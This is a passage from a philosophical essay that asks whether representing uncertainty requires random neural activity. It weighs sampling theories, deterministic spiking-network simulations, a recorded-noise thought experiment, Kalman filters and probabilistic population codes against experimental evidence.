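The two kinds of activity became more alike as the animals grew older. In adults, the activity in darkness was closer to the activity during natural films than to the activity during artificial patterns such as moving stripes. Shuffling the darkness recordings separately for each electrode keeps every firing rate but destroys the coordination between electrodes. This shuffling made the match with the films worse, so the resemblance involves whole patterns of activity and not just similar firing rates.

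The hypothesis predicts this result, but a simpler process might also produce it. A circuit that has often produced certain patterns of activity may repeat them without a stimulus. Activity in the dark would then resemble past experience even if nothing in the brain treated the patterns as possibilities with probabilities.

Two simulations from 2025 show how a circuit could learn to reproduce the right proportions. In *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences*, the connections in a network of model neurons change to reduce the mismatch between the activity stimuli evoke and the activity the network generates by itself. Groups of neurons come to reactivate spontaneously about as often as their stimuli occurred. Asabuki and Clopath (2025) extend the approach to how one stimulus follows another in *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment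 in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity*. Both simulations make the hypothesis more biologically plausible, but they don't test whether an animal's brain uses the replayed patterns as samples.

Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, derived a more specific prediction. Their model treats a small patch of an image as a sum of simple striped features, multiplied by an overall contrast. A neuron's membrane voltage represents how strongly its feature is present in the current sample, and voltages about 20 milliseconds apart count as separate samples. The average voltage represents the best estimate and the variation around it represents the uncertainty, whereas in rival theories average firing represents both.

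The model predicts that a sharper image should reduce the variation, because a faint image leaves more possibilities open. Rotating the stripes should change the average response but have little effect on the variation, since a viewer is about as sure of one angle as of another.

In other researchers' published recordings from anaesthetised cats, the membrane voltage did vary less at high contrast, even when the stripes were at an angle that hardly drove the neuron. The variation changed only a little with the angle. Orbán and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from awake macaques. Because the variance of a neuron's spike count tends to rise with its mean, they divided the variance by the mean. This ratio fell clearly as contrast increased, but showed no reliable change with the angle of the stripes (p = 0.47). The agreement is more impressive because they had set most of the model's parameters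 from photographs of natural scenes and tuned only three to neural recordings. Festa, Aschner and colleagues likewise found that variability in this area reflects the statistical structure of what animals see (*Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics*, 2021).

Contrast affects more than uncertainty, however. A strong image might reduce variability simply by stabilizing the circuit. The effect also seems too small for the theory. When an image appears, the variance in the primary visual cortex falls by less than half, whereas a person's confidence about what she is seeing may change by orders of magnitude. Orbán and colleagues reply that later stages of processing can turn a modest change into a large one, and they show this in an extended version of their model.

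Haefner and colleagues, who include supporters of sampling and of its rivals, think it is unclear whether any recording could distinguish between the theories without an assumption about the brain's internal model. If a prediction fails, a supporter of sampling can say that the brain does sample, but from a different model. Haefner and colleagues also argue that neural activity represents probabilities only if the rest of the brain uses it in a way that respects the laws of probability. Being able to calculate probabilities from the activity is not enough, because a scientist could in principle do that from the activity of the retina.

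So far the evidence does not meet that standard. Orbán and colleagues found that, in their model, taking changes in variability into account often makes it much easier to work out which stimulus the neurons are responding to. This shows that the variability contains useful information, but not that a real brain uses it. The sampling theory of the early visual cortex also requires the brain to represent uncertainty about many features of what it sees, not only those that matter to a decision. Someone looking for her bicycle in a crowded rack, for example, might represent uncertainty about its colour, its shape and many other features, or only about where it is. In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) argue that behavioural experiments have not yet shown which of these the brain does.

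### Evidence from guesses and judgments

Sampling could also explain why one person gives different answers to the same question. In the clearest case, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer usually sees first one and then the other, although neither picture changes. Icard describes a model, similar to his room network, that treats each switch as a move to a new sample. The model reproduces the distribution of times between switches, which earlier explanations could account for only with special assumptions.

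For ordinary factual questions, people may remember their first answer and repeat it. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them again without warning. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess was on average. The advantage was greater when people guessed three weeks apart than when they guessed twice on the same day.

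The first of these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mean of any two different guesses has a smaller squared error than the guesses have on average, whatever process produced them. For example, if the right answer is 50 and someone guesses 30 and then 60, the squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. The mean of the guesses is 45, which has a squared error of 25.

The effect of the delay is more informative. We would expect it if remembering the first answer makes a second sample less independent, and if that memory fades within three weeks. But people might also recall different facts on different days and reason from those. Neither result shows that the spread of someone's guesses matches how unsure she is. A better test would be to check whether her answers vary more on questions where she is less confident and more often wrong.

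People also vary their choices when consistency would serve them better. In a typical experiment, one of two answers is correct on 70% of trials, but many participants choose it on only about 70% of trials instead of always. Someone who drew one sample on each trial and answered accordingly would do the same. Icard reports that Vul and colleagues (2014) looked across several decades of such studies and found that people's choices were consistent with drawing more samples when more was at stake.

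But the pattern need not come from sampling when experimenters pool answers from many people. If 70% of participants always choose one answer and the rest always choose the other, the group's choices match the odds even though nobody's choices vary. Icard notes that simulated populations of deterministic agents have evolved this behaviour. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations only by collecting repeated answers from the same person.

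Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, use small samples to explain why people's probability judgments often break the laws of probability. They imagine a visitor at a village fair who wonders how likely she is to knock a coconut off its stick. She recalls or imagines some throws and counts the successes. If she imagines one throw and it succeeds, the plain frequency is one out of one, which would make her certain. Zhu and colleagues propose that people allow for small samples by adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures:

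estimate = (successes + β) / (samples + 2β).

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds. Nine successes in ten throws give 10/12, or 83%, instead of the plain frequency of 90%. The correction pulls all estimates towards the middle, so it would explain why people tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The correction also makes people's judgments inconsistent. From the same throw, the visitor would give a probability of 2/3 to hitting the coconut, 2/3 to hitting it and knocking it off, and 1/3 to hitting it and not knocking it off. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Drawing new samples for each question creates further inconsistencies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave a higher number for words ending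 in "ing", although all of those words also have "n" as the sixth letter. Words ending in "ing" are easier to recall, so someone sampling from memory would find more of them.

Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments to compare their sampling theory with one that attributes the same biases to random noise. Both theories predict the same average judgments about single events and combinations of events, but they differ about conditional probabilities, such as the probability of rain given wind. The sampling theory better matched people's average judgments. Researchers can't directly observe how many samples people draw, and the number they assume affects which theory better fits the full range of each person's answers.

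### Variability from imperfect inference

Jeffrey Beck and colleagues argue in *Not noisy, just wrong* (2012) that much of the variability in behaviour comes instead from imperfect inference. In a complicated task, the brain uses a simplified rule to combine its evidence. A poor rule exaggerates small differences in the input from one trial to the next, even if the rule itself involves no chance.

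Suppose an observer judges the tilt of a surface from two cues whose errors vary independently across trials, with standard deviations of 1 degree and 5 degrees. The best rule gives the first cue 25 times as much weight as the second, and its estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.98 degrees. If the observer instead gives the cues equal weight, her estimates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²)/2, or about 2.55 degrees. Her answers then vary more than twice as much as they need to, even though she always applies the same rule and adds no noise of her own.

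If this is the main source of variability, the spread of people's answers is a poor guide to the uncertainty their brains represent. The observer who averages the cues might believe that her estimate is accurate to within one degree. Her answers would vary because of a mistake, and her brain need not represent how much they vary.

Supporters of sampling can point to cases where the stimulus does not change. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input, so imperfect inference cannot by itself explain why a viewer's perception keeps switching between two unchanging pictures. But unreliable synapses could supply small differences inside the brain, and a poor rule would magnify those too.

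Supporters have a stronger reply, based on recordings from the visual cortex. Orbán and colleagues argue that if a circuit merely passed on the variability in its input, sharper images should make a neuron's responses vary more, both between different images and between repetitions of the same image. In the recordings, responses varied more between images but less between repetitions, as the sampling hypothesis predicts. This counts against a simple linear circuit that transmits noise, though a more complicated form of imperfect inference might still produce the same pattern.

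Both explanations can be true. A person who draws three samples when she needs 160 is both sampling and reasoning imperfectly. Some effects that look like errors may come from stopping too soon. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. A network like Icard's similarly stays close to its starting state if it runs only briefly. Falk Lieder and colleagues have reproduced much of the data on this bias with a sampling model that starts from the suggested number.

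### Judgments that do not rest on samples

Besides explicit calculations, Icard excludes some informal opinions from his sampling theory. His example is his own opinion on whether P equals NP, which is, roughly, the question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He thinks the answer is very likely no. He bases this opinion on the views of experts and on mathematical evidence, not on being able to imagine more scenarios in which the answer is no.

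Icard also describes a die with five red sides and one green side. Asked to guess the colour of a single roll, any adult will say red. Someone who guessed by drawing one sample would say green one time in six, and someone who went with the majority of three samples would still say green about 7% of the time. People evidently know the odds and choose the better bet without sampling.

A harder problem for his account is that what comes to mind may not match what a person believes. A hiker who sees a snake may immediately picture a deadly bite, even if she knows that most snakes in the area are harmless. Lieder and colleagues suggest that the mind samples extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. They estimate that a driver who sampled accidents at their true frequency would need 700 million samples to have an even chance of thinking of one before sending a text message. Oversampling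 disasters is useful, but if a credence is just a propensity to produce samples, the hiker has a high credence that the snake is dangerous, whatever odds she would give.

Icard is inclined to accept this conclusion. The hiker's fright shows that part of her mind treats the danger as likely, even if she would reject that estimate on reflection. He admits that this reply does not cover every case, because someone can keep picturing the snake reciting Shakespeare without coming to expect it. He has no general way to tell which imagined events count as samples from a person's beliefs.

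Even if the sampling hypothesis were entirely correct within the limits Icard sets, it would show only that some minds represent some of their uncertainty through variable activity. The argument from representation requires a much stronger premise, that no mind can represent uncertainty in any other way. Icard's own opinion about P and NP counts against that premise, because he holds it with less than full confidence and without drawing samples. To keep the premise, a critic would have to deny that Icard is uncertain whether P equals NP.

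## Whether the variability has to be random

Suppose the sampling hypothesis is true, and the walker on the moor is unsure what she sees because her visual cortex represents a person about three quarters of the time and a post the rest. That would not explain why the samples vary. In *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*, Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011) call stochastic features of neural networks "necessary ingredients" of this kind of computation. But the features they name, variation between trials and spontaneous activity, can also occur in a deterministic network.

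### Where the variability comes from

In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), the neuroscientists Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski found that single neurons respond reliably to repeats of the same fluctuating input. Icard, in *Why Be Random?* (2019), interprets this to mean that a neuron's firing seems to be a deterministic function of its membrane voltage, which depends on signals from other neurons. If so, a neuron that fires differently on two trials has probably received different signals, and much of its variability comes from the rest of the network.

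The variability could still come from chance, and Icard suggests that its source might be as small as molecules. Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing*, compare possible sources. Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, open and close irregularly, but the voltage in neurons that receive no input fluctuates by only microvolts. Sampling models need fluctuations of millivolts, about a thousand times larger. Unreliable synapses are a better candidate. Jordan and colleagues call the variability in synaptic responses substantial, though its role in sampling is unclear. Dold, Bytschok and colleagues (2019), in *Stochasticity from function*, think that most of this variability averages out, because neurons communicate through many contacts at once.

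Nobody knows, then, how much real chance affects a working brain. Simulations can at least show whether sampling needs any.

### Sampling with deterministic neurons

Petrovici, Bill and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic inference with spiking neurons in the high-conductance state*, simulated neurons that follow a fixed rule. Incoming signals raise or lower a neuron's voltage, which also leaks away over time. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron also received random pulses from outside the network. Under heavy bombardment, a neuron's probability of being active follows almost the same curve as that of a unit in Icard's furniture network, so connected neurons of this kind can sample from the same kinds of distribution.

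Five neurons, each either active or inactive, can form 32 patterns. In ten seconds of simulated time, the network produced these patterns in the right proportions, as precisely as a run of that length allows. Much longer runs revealed small systematic errors. Petrovici, Bill and colleagues found in *Stochastic inference with deterministic spiking neurons* (2018) that the mismatch eventually levels off above zero, whereas an ideal network of inherently random neurons keeps getting closer to its target. Networks of 500 neurons also sampled accurately when their connections were weak. Strong connections made the neurons fire more in step and distorted the proportions of the rarer patterns.

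The neurons in these simulations are deterministic, but the random pulses they receive come from outside. Dold and colleagues removed the pulses and simulated 100 networks of six neurons each, connecting every network to some of the others. Each network had its own distribution to sample from, and its activity served as noise for its neighbours. Some neurons fired spontaneously because of their starting settings, and inhibitory connections soon broke up their regular rhythm. A learning rule then compared how often two neurons in a network were active together with how often they should have been, and adjusted the connection between them.

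Dold and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero means a perfect match. After training, the median was 0.00106, compared with 0.00105 for similar networks with their own random pulses. A coin that lands heads a little over 52% of the time differs from a fair coin by about as much. The starting settings and target distributions came from random draws, but no noise entered the simulation while it ran.

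Dold and colleagues also built 15 networks of four neurons on a chip with analogue components. The median mismatch was 0.040, compared with 0.025 with random pulses. These are about the mismatches between a fair coin and coins that land heads 64% and 61% of the time. The chip's components are imperfect and it sometimes loses signals, so the experiment tests whether the method works on unreliable hardware, but not whether it works without physical noise.

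In another simulation, four larger networks learned to recognise and draw handwritten characters. One of them classified 91.5% of test images correctly, compared with 94.0% for the conventional Boltzmann machines from which Dold and colleagues had derived its settings. When they showed a network only the top of a letter that could be a B or an R, it alternated between images of the two. Its internal state kept changing although the input stayed the same. So when a viewer's perception switches between two unchanging pictures, her brain may contain no source of chance.

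Jordan and colleagues instead used a separate deterministic network to supply noise to a sampling network. Real random sources cause a problem when sampling units have to share them. If each of 100 units takes 200 inputs from a pool of 222 independent random sources, any two units share about 180 sources. The shared inputs push both units up or down together, which distorts the samples. In the deterministic network, inhibitory feedback shapes the sources' activity so that these shared effects partly cancel. Over a wide range of network sizes, the samples were about as accurate as with a private random source for each unit, and more accurate than with shared random sources.

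The method fails if the noise network is so densely connected that its activity settles into a fixed state. The main simulations still had some randomness, because the units updated at randomly drawn times. A version with spiking neurons showed the same pattern of results.

A deterministic network can keep producing irregular activity if it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state grow rapidly. Under the doubling rule from the first section, for example, starting values of 0.3 and 0.300001 become 0.20 and 0.46 after eighteen steps. *Deformation of Attractor Landscape via Cholinergic Presynaptic Modulations* cites observations of chaos in single neurons outside the body, including the squid giant axon.

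*Where's the Noise?* describes a fully deterministic network that learns to produce some of the features expected of a brain that samples. So although the recordings from ferrets, cats and macaques may be evidence of sampling, they don't show that the samples depend on chance.

Even the "random" networks in these comparisons are usually deterministic in the same sense as the dice program, because a simulation on an ordinary computer normally gets its noise from a pseudo-random generator.

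### A brain with recorded noise

We can illustrate what difference the source of the noise makes by imagining that a surgeon replaces every chance event in the walker's visual cortex with a recording. The recording contains millions of numbers between 0 and 1, generated last year from a radioactive source. They have the same statistics as her original noise but no connection with anything on the moor. Wherever chance would have determined whether a signal crossed a synapse, the next number in the recording now does. Her visual cortex and the recording together form a deterministic system.

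To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each sample depends on one number. The next eight are 0.62, 0.91, 0.08, 0.79, 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 and 0.70. Her cortex produces a person if the number is below the probability of a person given the evidence, and a post otherwise. In the fog that probability is 0.75, so the eight numbers yield six people and two posts. If the shape were thinner, so that a post was three times as likely as a person, the probability would be 0.25 and the same numbers would yield two people and six posts.

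The surgeon had to record the noise and not the samples because a recording of the samples would not respond to what she saw, just as the program's display did not respond to evidence once somebody had fixed it at 0.30. The recording would run person, post, person, post, and then person four more times. This would match her original experience in the fog exactly, but it would still give six people and two posts if the shape looked like a post, or if the fog lifted and nothing was there.

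With the recorded noise, a companion on the moor would notice no change. The walker would hesitate just as often, and she would call out or keep quiet in the same circumstances. Someone with a copy of the recording and a complete description of her brain could predict her samples, and if her brain ever returned to exactly the same state at the same point in the recording, she would repeat herself. A very short recording would be a problem because it would keep returning to the same numbers. The walker has no access to the recording, so a long one would make her more predictable only to someone else who did.

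Her evidence still fits both a person and a post, and the spread of her samples still guides what she does. If sampling made her uncertain before the operation, it is hard to see why she would be certain after it. The recorded numbers did come from chance events, but those events happened a year before she looked, and the delay makes no difference to how her brain uses the numbers.

### Whether a propensity needs real chance

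The best reply to this thought experiment uses Icard's own theory. Suppose a credence is a propensity to produce some samples more often than others, and a propensity is a real chance. After the operation, the walker's brain state and the current place in the recording determine the next sample, so its probability is either 0 or 1. On this reply, she had a credence of 0.75 that a person was there before the operation, and afterwards she only appears to have that credence.

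Icard uses a looser notion of propensity. He does not analyse it, and requires only that we can make sense of "relatively objective" statements, such as that a roulette wheel has a 1/38 chance of landing on 7. He even allows that someone might explain propensities in terms of subjective probability.

His examples need this flexibility. The position and speed of a pebble as it enters Galton's board largely determine which slot it reaches, and the same is true of a roulette ball. Suppose the ball circles a 38-pocket wheel twenty times before it drops, passing 760 pockets. If it slows at a constant rate, the distance it travels is proportional to the square of its starting speed, so a throw that is 1% faster carries it about 2% further, or 15 pockets. A 2.5% variation in speed is enough to cover all 38. No croupier can control the throw that finely, so the ball lands in each pocket about equally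 often. The 1/38 chance depends on how the wheel is built and the ordinary range of throws, and it would be the same if the laws of physics were deterministic.

The walker has a propensity in the same sense. If the recording started at any of its millions of positions while she looked at the shape in the fog, about three quarters of the samples over a long stretch would be people. This propensity would be an objective chance on List and Pivato's view that real chances can exist at a coarser level of description.

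There is a good reason to leave the recording out of our description of her, even though a critic could object that her credence then depends on how finely we describe her. The parts of her brain that decide whether to call out receive the samples but have no access to the recording, so the probabilities that matter to her decisions are the ones that remain without it.

If the variability must be fundamentally random, as the critic can still insist, then a roulette wheel may have no propensity to land on 7, and we could not tell whether the walker was uncertain even before the operation. Her uncertainty would depend on whether her synapses are fundamentally random or just too complicated to predict, and no evidence about her hesitation, choices or bets would settle that.

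### Why it can still pay to be random

Even if uncertainty does not require chance, a mind might benefit from acting at random, though standard decision theory offers little support for this. The expected value of choosing randomly between two actions is a weighted average of their expected values, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. This is why always answering "dry" was a better policy than answering "rain" on 30% of cloudy mornings.

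Icard identifies two situations in which randomness can still be rational. One is when the best plan an agent has found is a random one and she has no time to find a better one. A footballer taking a penalty may doubt that she can outguess the goalkeeper. If she picks a side at random, he will go the wrong way half the time, however well he reads her intentions.

The other situation is limited memory. Suppose a guesser must work out whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Both possibilities are equally likely at first, and the guesser can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic method is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% from then on. This method is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but only 57% after 200, because even the 99% coin eventually produces a tail. A guesser that can randomize can do better. If it still switches to 90% after a tail,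 but has about a 3% chance of switching back to 99% after each head, it will be right at least 77% of the time after any number of tosses beyond a few dozen.

A pseudo-random generator inside the guesser would not give the same advantage without extra memory, since the guesser has to store the generator's current number. An outside source would give the advantage without that memory, and it need not be fundamentally random. Icard mentions that for some tasks it is enough to check whether the second hand of a clock is on an odd or an even number.

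Pigeons seem to respond to limits of this kind. In a 1993 experiment that Icard describes, Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for pecking left and right keys in a balanced way. The pigeons learned to alternate when they had to balance single pecks, and to peck left twice and then right twice when they had to balance pairs. No pigeon learned the repeating pattern of eight pecks required to balance groups of three. Almost all of them instead came to peck in sequences that statistical tests could not distinguish from random ones.

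In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) is more doubtful that random choice is rational. If someone strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking either option, she may be disappointed as soon as it lands, because she now has an option she liked less than the toss, and she would rather toss again.

Zollman considers memory limits a stronger justification, but they lead to a similar problem. In one of his examples, a forgetful professor must turn just after the second of two identical barns to get home. Getting home is worth 3 to her, turning too early is worth 0 and missing the turn is worth 1. She can't remember whether she has already passed a barn, so without randomness she can only turn at the first barn and get 0, or never turn and get 1. Turning with probability 1/4 at each barn has an expected value of 9/8. But when she reaches a barn, she calculates a 3/7 probability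 that it is the second one. Turning immediately is then worth 9/7, so she wants to abandon the plan that was best when she set out.

Whether or not these doubts are justified, they concern randomness in what an agent does, which is different from uncertainty about the world. Zollman simplifies a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player has a card with a number between 0 and 1, and the higher card wins. One player's card lies face up, and the other player, who can see both cards, decides whether to bet. Suppose the face-up card is 0.5 and the other player's card is lower. Her best strategy is to bluff half the time. She could toss a coin, but she could equally well follow a fixed rule and bluff whenever her card is below 0.25. Her opponent can't see her card, so he can't tell the two methods apart. Either way, she is certain that she holds the losing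 card.

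## Representing uncertainty without variability

The surgeon's recording removed chance from the walker's visual cortex, but her neural activity still changed from moment to moment. The rain program represents a probability without such variation, but it covers only two alternatives. A fixed state can also represent a distribution over infinitely many values, such as possible temperatures. It needs only a few numbers, called parameters, that determine the distribution's shape. Neuroscientists call neural codes of this kind parametric.

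### A filter for a constant temperature

A Kalman filter is an algorithm that estimates a quantity from noisy readings. It stores its current estimate and a variance, which measures how far off the estimate may be. Suppose one receives readings from a thermometer in a cellar whose temperature never changes. The filter starts with an estimate of 20 degrees and a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 degrees), and it assumes that the thermometer's errors have a variance of 1. After each reading, it applies three formulas:

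gain = variance / (variance + sensor variance)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

new variance = (1 − gain) × old variance

The gain for the first reading is 4/5, or 0.8, and the variance falls to 0.8. If the reading is 22.5, the estimate moves 80% of the way to it, to 22.0. The gain for the second reading is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and the variance falls to about 0.44. If that reading is 21.1, the estimate moves to 21.6. Precision, the reciprocal of variance, gives a quicker way to calculate the variances. Each reading adds 1 to the precision, so it rises from 1/4 to 1.25 after one reading and 2.25 after two, and 1/2.25 is about 0.44.

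Every step is deterministic. If somebody paused the program after the second reading, nothing in it would vary, but its two stored numbers would still define a bell curve. That curve gives a probability of about 7% that the cellar is warmer than 22.6 degrees, for example, and about 55% that it is between 21.1 and 22.1.

The filter uses the variance to set how far its estimate moves towards each new reading. Storing the variance with the estimate also lets the filter discard old readings. Koblinger and colleagues point out that a system could choose an action directly from its observations, without computing a posterior, but it would need access to all the relevant past observations. It would also need a new rule whenever the task changed. With a posterior, the owner can use the same estimate and variance to help decide whether to store wine or cheese in the cellar, and whether to take another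 reading first.

### When the sensor breaks

The formulas for the variance don't use the readings, so an engineer could print the whole series (4, 0.8, 0.44, 0.31 and so on) before switching the thermometer on. A critic might reasonably compare the filter's variance to the display that somebody fixed at 0.30.

Suppose the thermometer breaks after the second reading and shows 35 degrees from then on. The filter predicts a third reading of 21.6 with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the actual reading is 11 standard deviations away. The filter still moves its estimate to 25.7 and lowers its variance to 0.31. After eight broken readings, its estimate is 32.1 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.31. If the cellar is really at 21.5 degrees, this estimate is off by 34 standard deviations.

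The objection is correct about this filter, but the problem comes from the filter's assumptions rather than its determinism. The filter treats it as certain that the temperature is constant and that the sensor's variance is 1. If both were true, each reading would provide the same amount of information, and the filter's variance should depend only on the number of readings. Adding randomness would not correct a false assumption. Sampling from the filter's final distribution would produce temperatures mostly between 31.4 and 32.7 degrees, which would be just as badly wrong.

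A further deterministic rule does help. Whenever a reading misses the prediction by more than two predicted standard deviations, the filter raises the assumed sensor variance until that variance and the estimate's variance add up to the square of the miss. It uses the higher value for that reading and later ones. The third reading misses by 13.4 degrees, which squared is about 180, so the assumed sensor variance rises from 1 to about 179. The gain drops to 0.0025, so the estimate stays at 21.6 and its variance at 0.44. After eight broken readings, the estimate has risen only to 21.9, and its variance is still about 0.44.

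If the third reading had been 21.3, the variance would have fallen to 0.31 as before. The filter's confidence now depends on how well it predicts its readings, although nothing in it is random. It also treats the thermometer as much less reliable, with its standard deviation for the next reading rising from 1.2 degrees to about 13.

Under this rule, a filter with only one thermometer cannot distinguish a broken sensor from a cellar that has really heated up to 35 degrees. It also cannot detect a constant error, such as a reading that is always two degrees too high. A second thermometer could reveal either problem, but random noise inside the filter would add no information about the cellar.

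### How a population of neurons can represent a distribution

Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) proposed that groups of neurons represent distributions using a probabilistic population code, a format that makes this kind of arithmetic easy. The code relies on the fact that many neurons in sensory areas have a preferred stimulus, such as a line at a particular tilt, and fire less the more a stimulus differs from it. A neuron's tuning curve is a graph of its average response to each stimulus.

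In a simple example, someone touches a tilted rod in the dark. Their neurons respond most to tilts of 0, 20, 40, 60 degrees and so on, each with a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The neurons tuned to 20, 40 and 60 degrees fire one, two and one spikes, and the others don't fire. If the neurons fire independently with Poisson noise, the standard model in which the variance of a spike count equals its mean, each spike is a separate piece of evidence. A spike from the neuron tuned to 40 degrees multiplies the probability of each possible tilt by the height of that neuron's tuning curve at that tilt.

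Multiplying the four bell curves gives a narrower one. Its centre is the average preferred tilt of the four spikes, which is 40 degrees. Its variance is the tuning curve's variance divided by the number of spikes, 400/4 = 100, so the standard deviation is 10 degrees. (This assumes that all tilts were equally likely beforehand and that the neurons cover them evenly.) The pattern of activity across the neurons therefore determines the best estimate, and the total number of spikes determines its precision.

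Now the person turns on a light and sees the rod as well. In a second population with the same tuning curves, the neurons that prefer 40, 60 and 80 degrees fire three, six and three spikes. By itself, this response represents a tilt of 60 degrees with a standard deviation of 5.8. A third population can combine the two cues by adding the responses of neurons with the same preferred tilt:

| Preferred tilt | Touch | Sight | Sum |
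|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40° | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 60° | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 80° | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total spikes | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Estimate | 40° | 60° | 55° |
| Standard deviation | 10° | 5.8° | 5° |

Bayes' rule gives exactly the same answer. It assigns sight three times as much weight as touch because sight has three times the precision. No neuron has to calculate those weights, because the more reliable sense has already produced more spikes. The precisions add, as they did in the filter.

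A brighter light might double every visual response. The estimate from sight would stay at 60 degrees, but its standard deviation would fall to 4.1 degrees, and the rest of the brain could use the same rule without measuring brightness separately. This works only if contrast changes the height of tuning curves and not their shape. Haefner and colleagues describe recordings in which that is approximately true, for tilt in the primary visual cortex and for direction of motion in another visual area.

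Other calculations are harder with a population code. If a person's head tilt is uncertain, her brain must average over the possible tilts to work out the rod's tilt relative to the ground, which requires multiplying and dividing neural responses. The distributed distributional code, a rival parametric scheme, makes averaging easy but combining cues difficult. A neuron's firing rate in this scheme is the average of its responses to the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a neuron would fire 10 spikes a second for a person and 2 for a post, and the probabilities are 75% and 25%, it fires 8 spikes a second. Haefner and colleagues explain that a Kalman filter for a changing quantity has to alternate between averaging and combining cues, so they suggest that different parts of the brain might use different codes.

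### The role of noise in a population code

Researchers describe the role of noise in population codes in apparently opposite ways. In *The redemption of noise*, a commentary on Ma and colleagues' paper, Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) call neural variability "a vital part" of how the brain encodes distributions under this theory, but Haefner and colleagues write that variability plays no computational role in these codes.

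The two descriptions are compatible. The statistics of the noise determine what a response means. Counts of one, two and one represent a standard deviation of 10 degrees because neurons with these tuning curves and Poisson noise could easily have produced those counts at a range of tilts. If the neurons gave exactly the same response to a given tilt every time, the same counts might identify the tilt much more precisely. Ma and colleagues also showed that a particular kind of variability allows the brain to combine evidence simply by adding responses.

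But once the rule for interpreting responses is established, a single response represents the uncertainty. Walker and colleagues distinguish the theories on this point. In a population code, the activity on one trial gives a posterior, whereas in a sampling code, the spread of the activity represents the uncertainty. The person touching the rod does not have to touch it again to see how much the counts change.

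A second touch would probably produce different spike counts. They might be one, three and one, which represent a standard deviation of 8.9 degrees instead of 10. The noise would then have changed her estimate of her own uncertainty, but that estimate doesn't measure the change.

A noiseless system could use a similar code. Haefner and colleagues' general definition makes the parameters of the distribution weighted sums of neural activity, and it doesn't require that activity to vary. A deterministic chip could store the numbers one, two and one and add them to the numbers from another sensor. Its designers would have to choose a rule that matched its sensors' actual errors, just as the filter needs a realistic sensor variance.

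### Evidence from people and monkeys

In 2015, Ruben van Bergen and colleagues tested whether activity in the human visual cortex contains this kind of information. Participants viewed striped patterns and reported their tilt while functional MRI recorded their brain activity by measuring changes in blood oxygen. The researchers modelled how each small region of the cortex responded to different tilts and how noise in different regions was related. They used Bayes' rule to convert the activity on each trial into a distribution over tilts. Participants' reports tended to be less precise when the distribution was wider. Scanner noise could also widen the distributions, but it could not make people's judgments worse.

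*Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* describes a later experiment that used the same type of analysis. The researchers set the contrast of the stripes to 1%, 5% or 10%. The decoded distributions were reliably wider at lower contrast, and the changes in width predicted participants' behaviour.

Two further studies looked for signs that people use this uncertainty. When people judge a pattern's tilt, the previous pattern often biases their judgment. This bias can be sensible when things usually change slowly, provided less reliable evidence gets less weight. Van Bergen and Jehee, in *Probabilistic representation in human visual cortex reflects uncertainty in serial decisions*, found that people's biases were consistent with this strategy. Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian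 probability in cortex*, found that people's reported confidence tracked the shape of the distributions decoded from their visual cortex.

Functional MRI combines the activity of very many neurons. A more direct test, published in 2020 by Edgar Walker, the first author of the review mentioned above, and different colleagues, used recordings from neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques. The monkeys had to decide whether the tilt of a striped pattern came from a narrow or a wide range, both centred on the same angle. The best decision depends on the viewer's uncertainty. Suppose the two ranges have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees and are equally common. A viewer whose measurements have a standard deviation of 1 degree should choose "wide" when the pattern seems more than 5.7 degrees from the centre. If the standard deviation is 10 degrees, she should choose "wide" only beyond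 13.4 degrees, because measurement error could easily make a pattern from the narrow range look far from the centre.

For each trial, Walker's group decoded a likelihood function from the neurons, which measures how well each possibility would explain the evidence, ignoring how common that possibility is. In the rain program, for example, dark clouds give rain a likelihood of 0.6 and no rain a likelihood of 0.35. The decoded functions predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best estimate of the tilt did, even when the researchers took the actual tilt into account. Fluctuations inside the brain therefore seem to affect both the uncertainty that the neurons represent and what the animal does.

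These experiments are good evidence that visual activity carries information about uncertainty that matters to behaviour, but they do not show which code the brain uses. Haefner and colleagues argue that Walker's result supports only the general claim that the brain represents posteriors, because variability in the evidence would produce a similar relationship between neural activity and choices under any of the codes. Researchers often cite as support for population codes that a neuron's spike variance roughly equals its mean, but these codes can accommodate other ratios of variance to mean. The fall in this ratio that Orbán and colleagues found at high contrast therefore does not rule them out.

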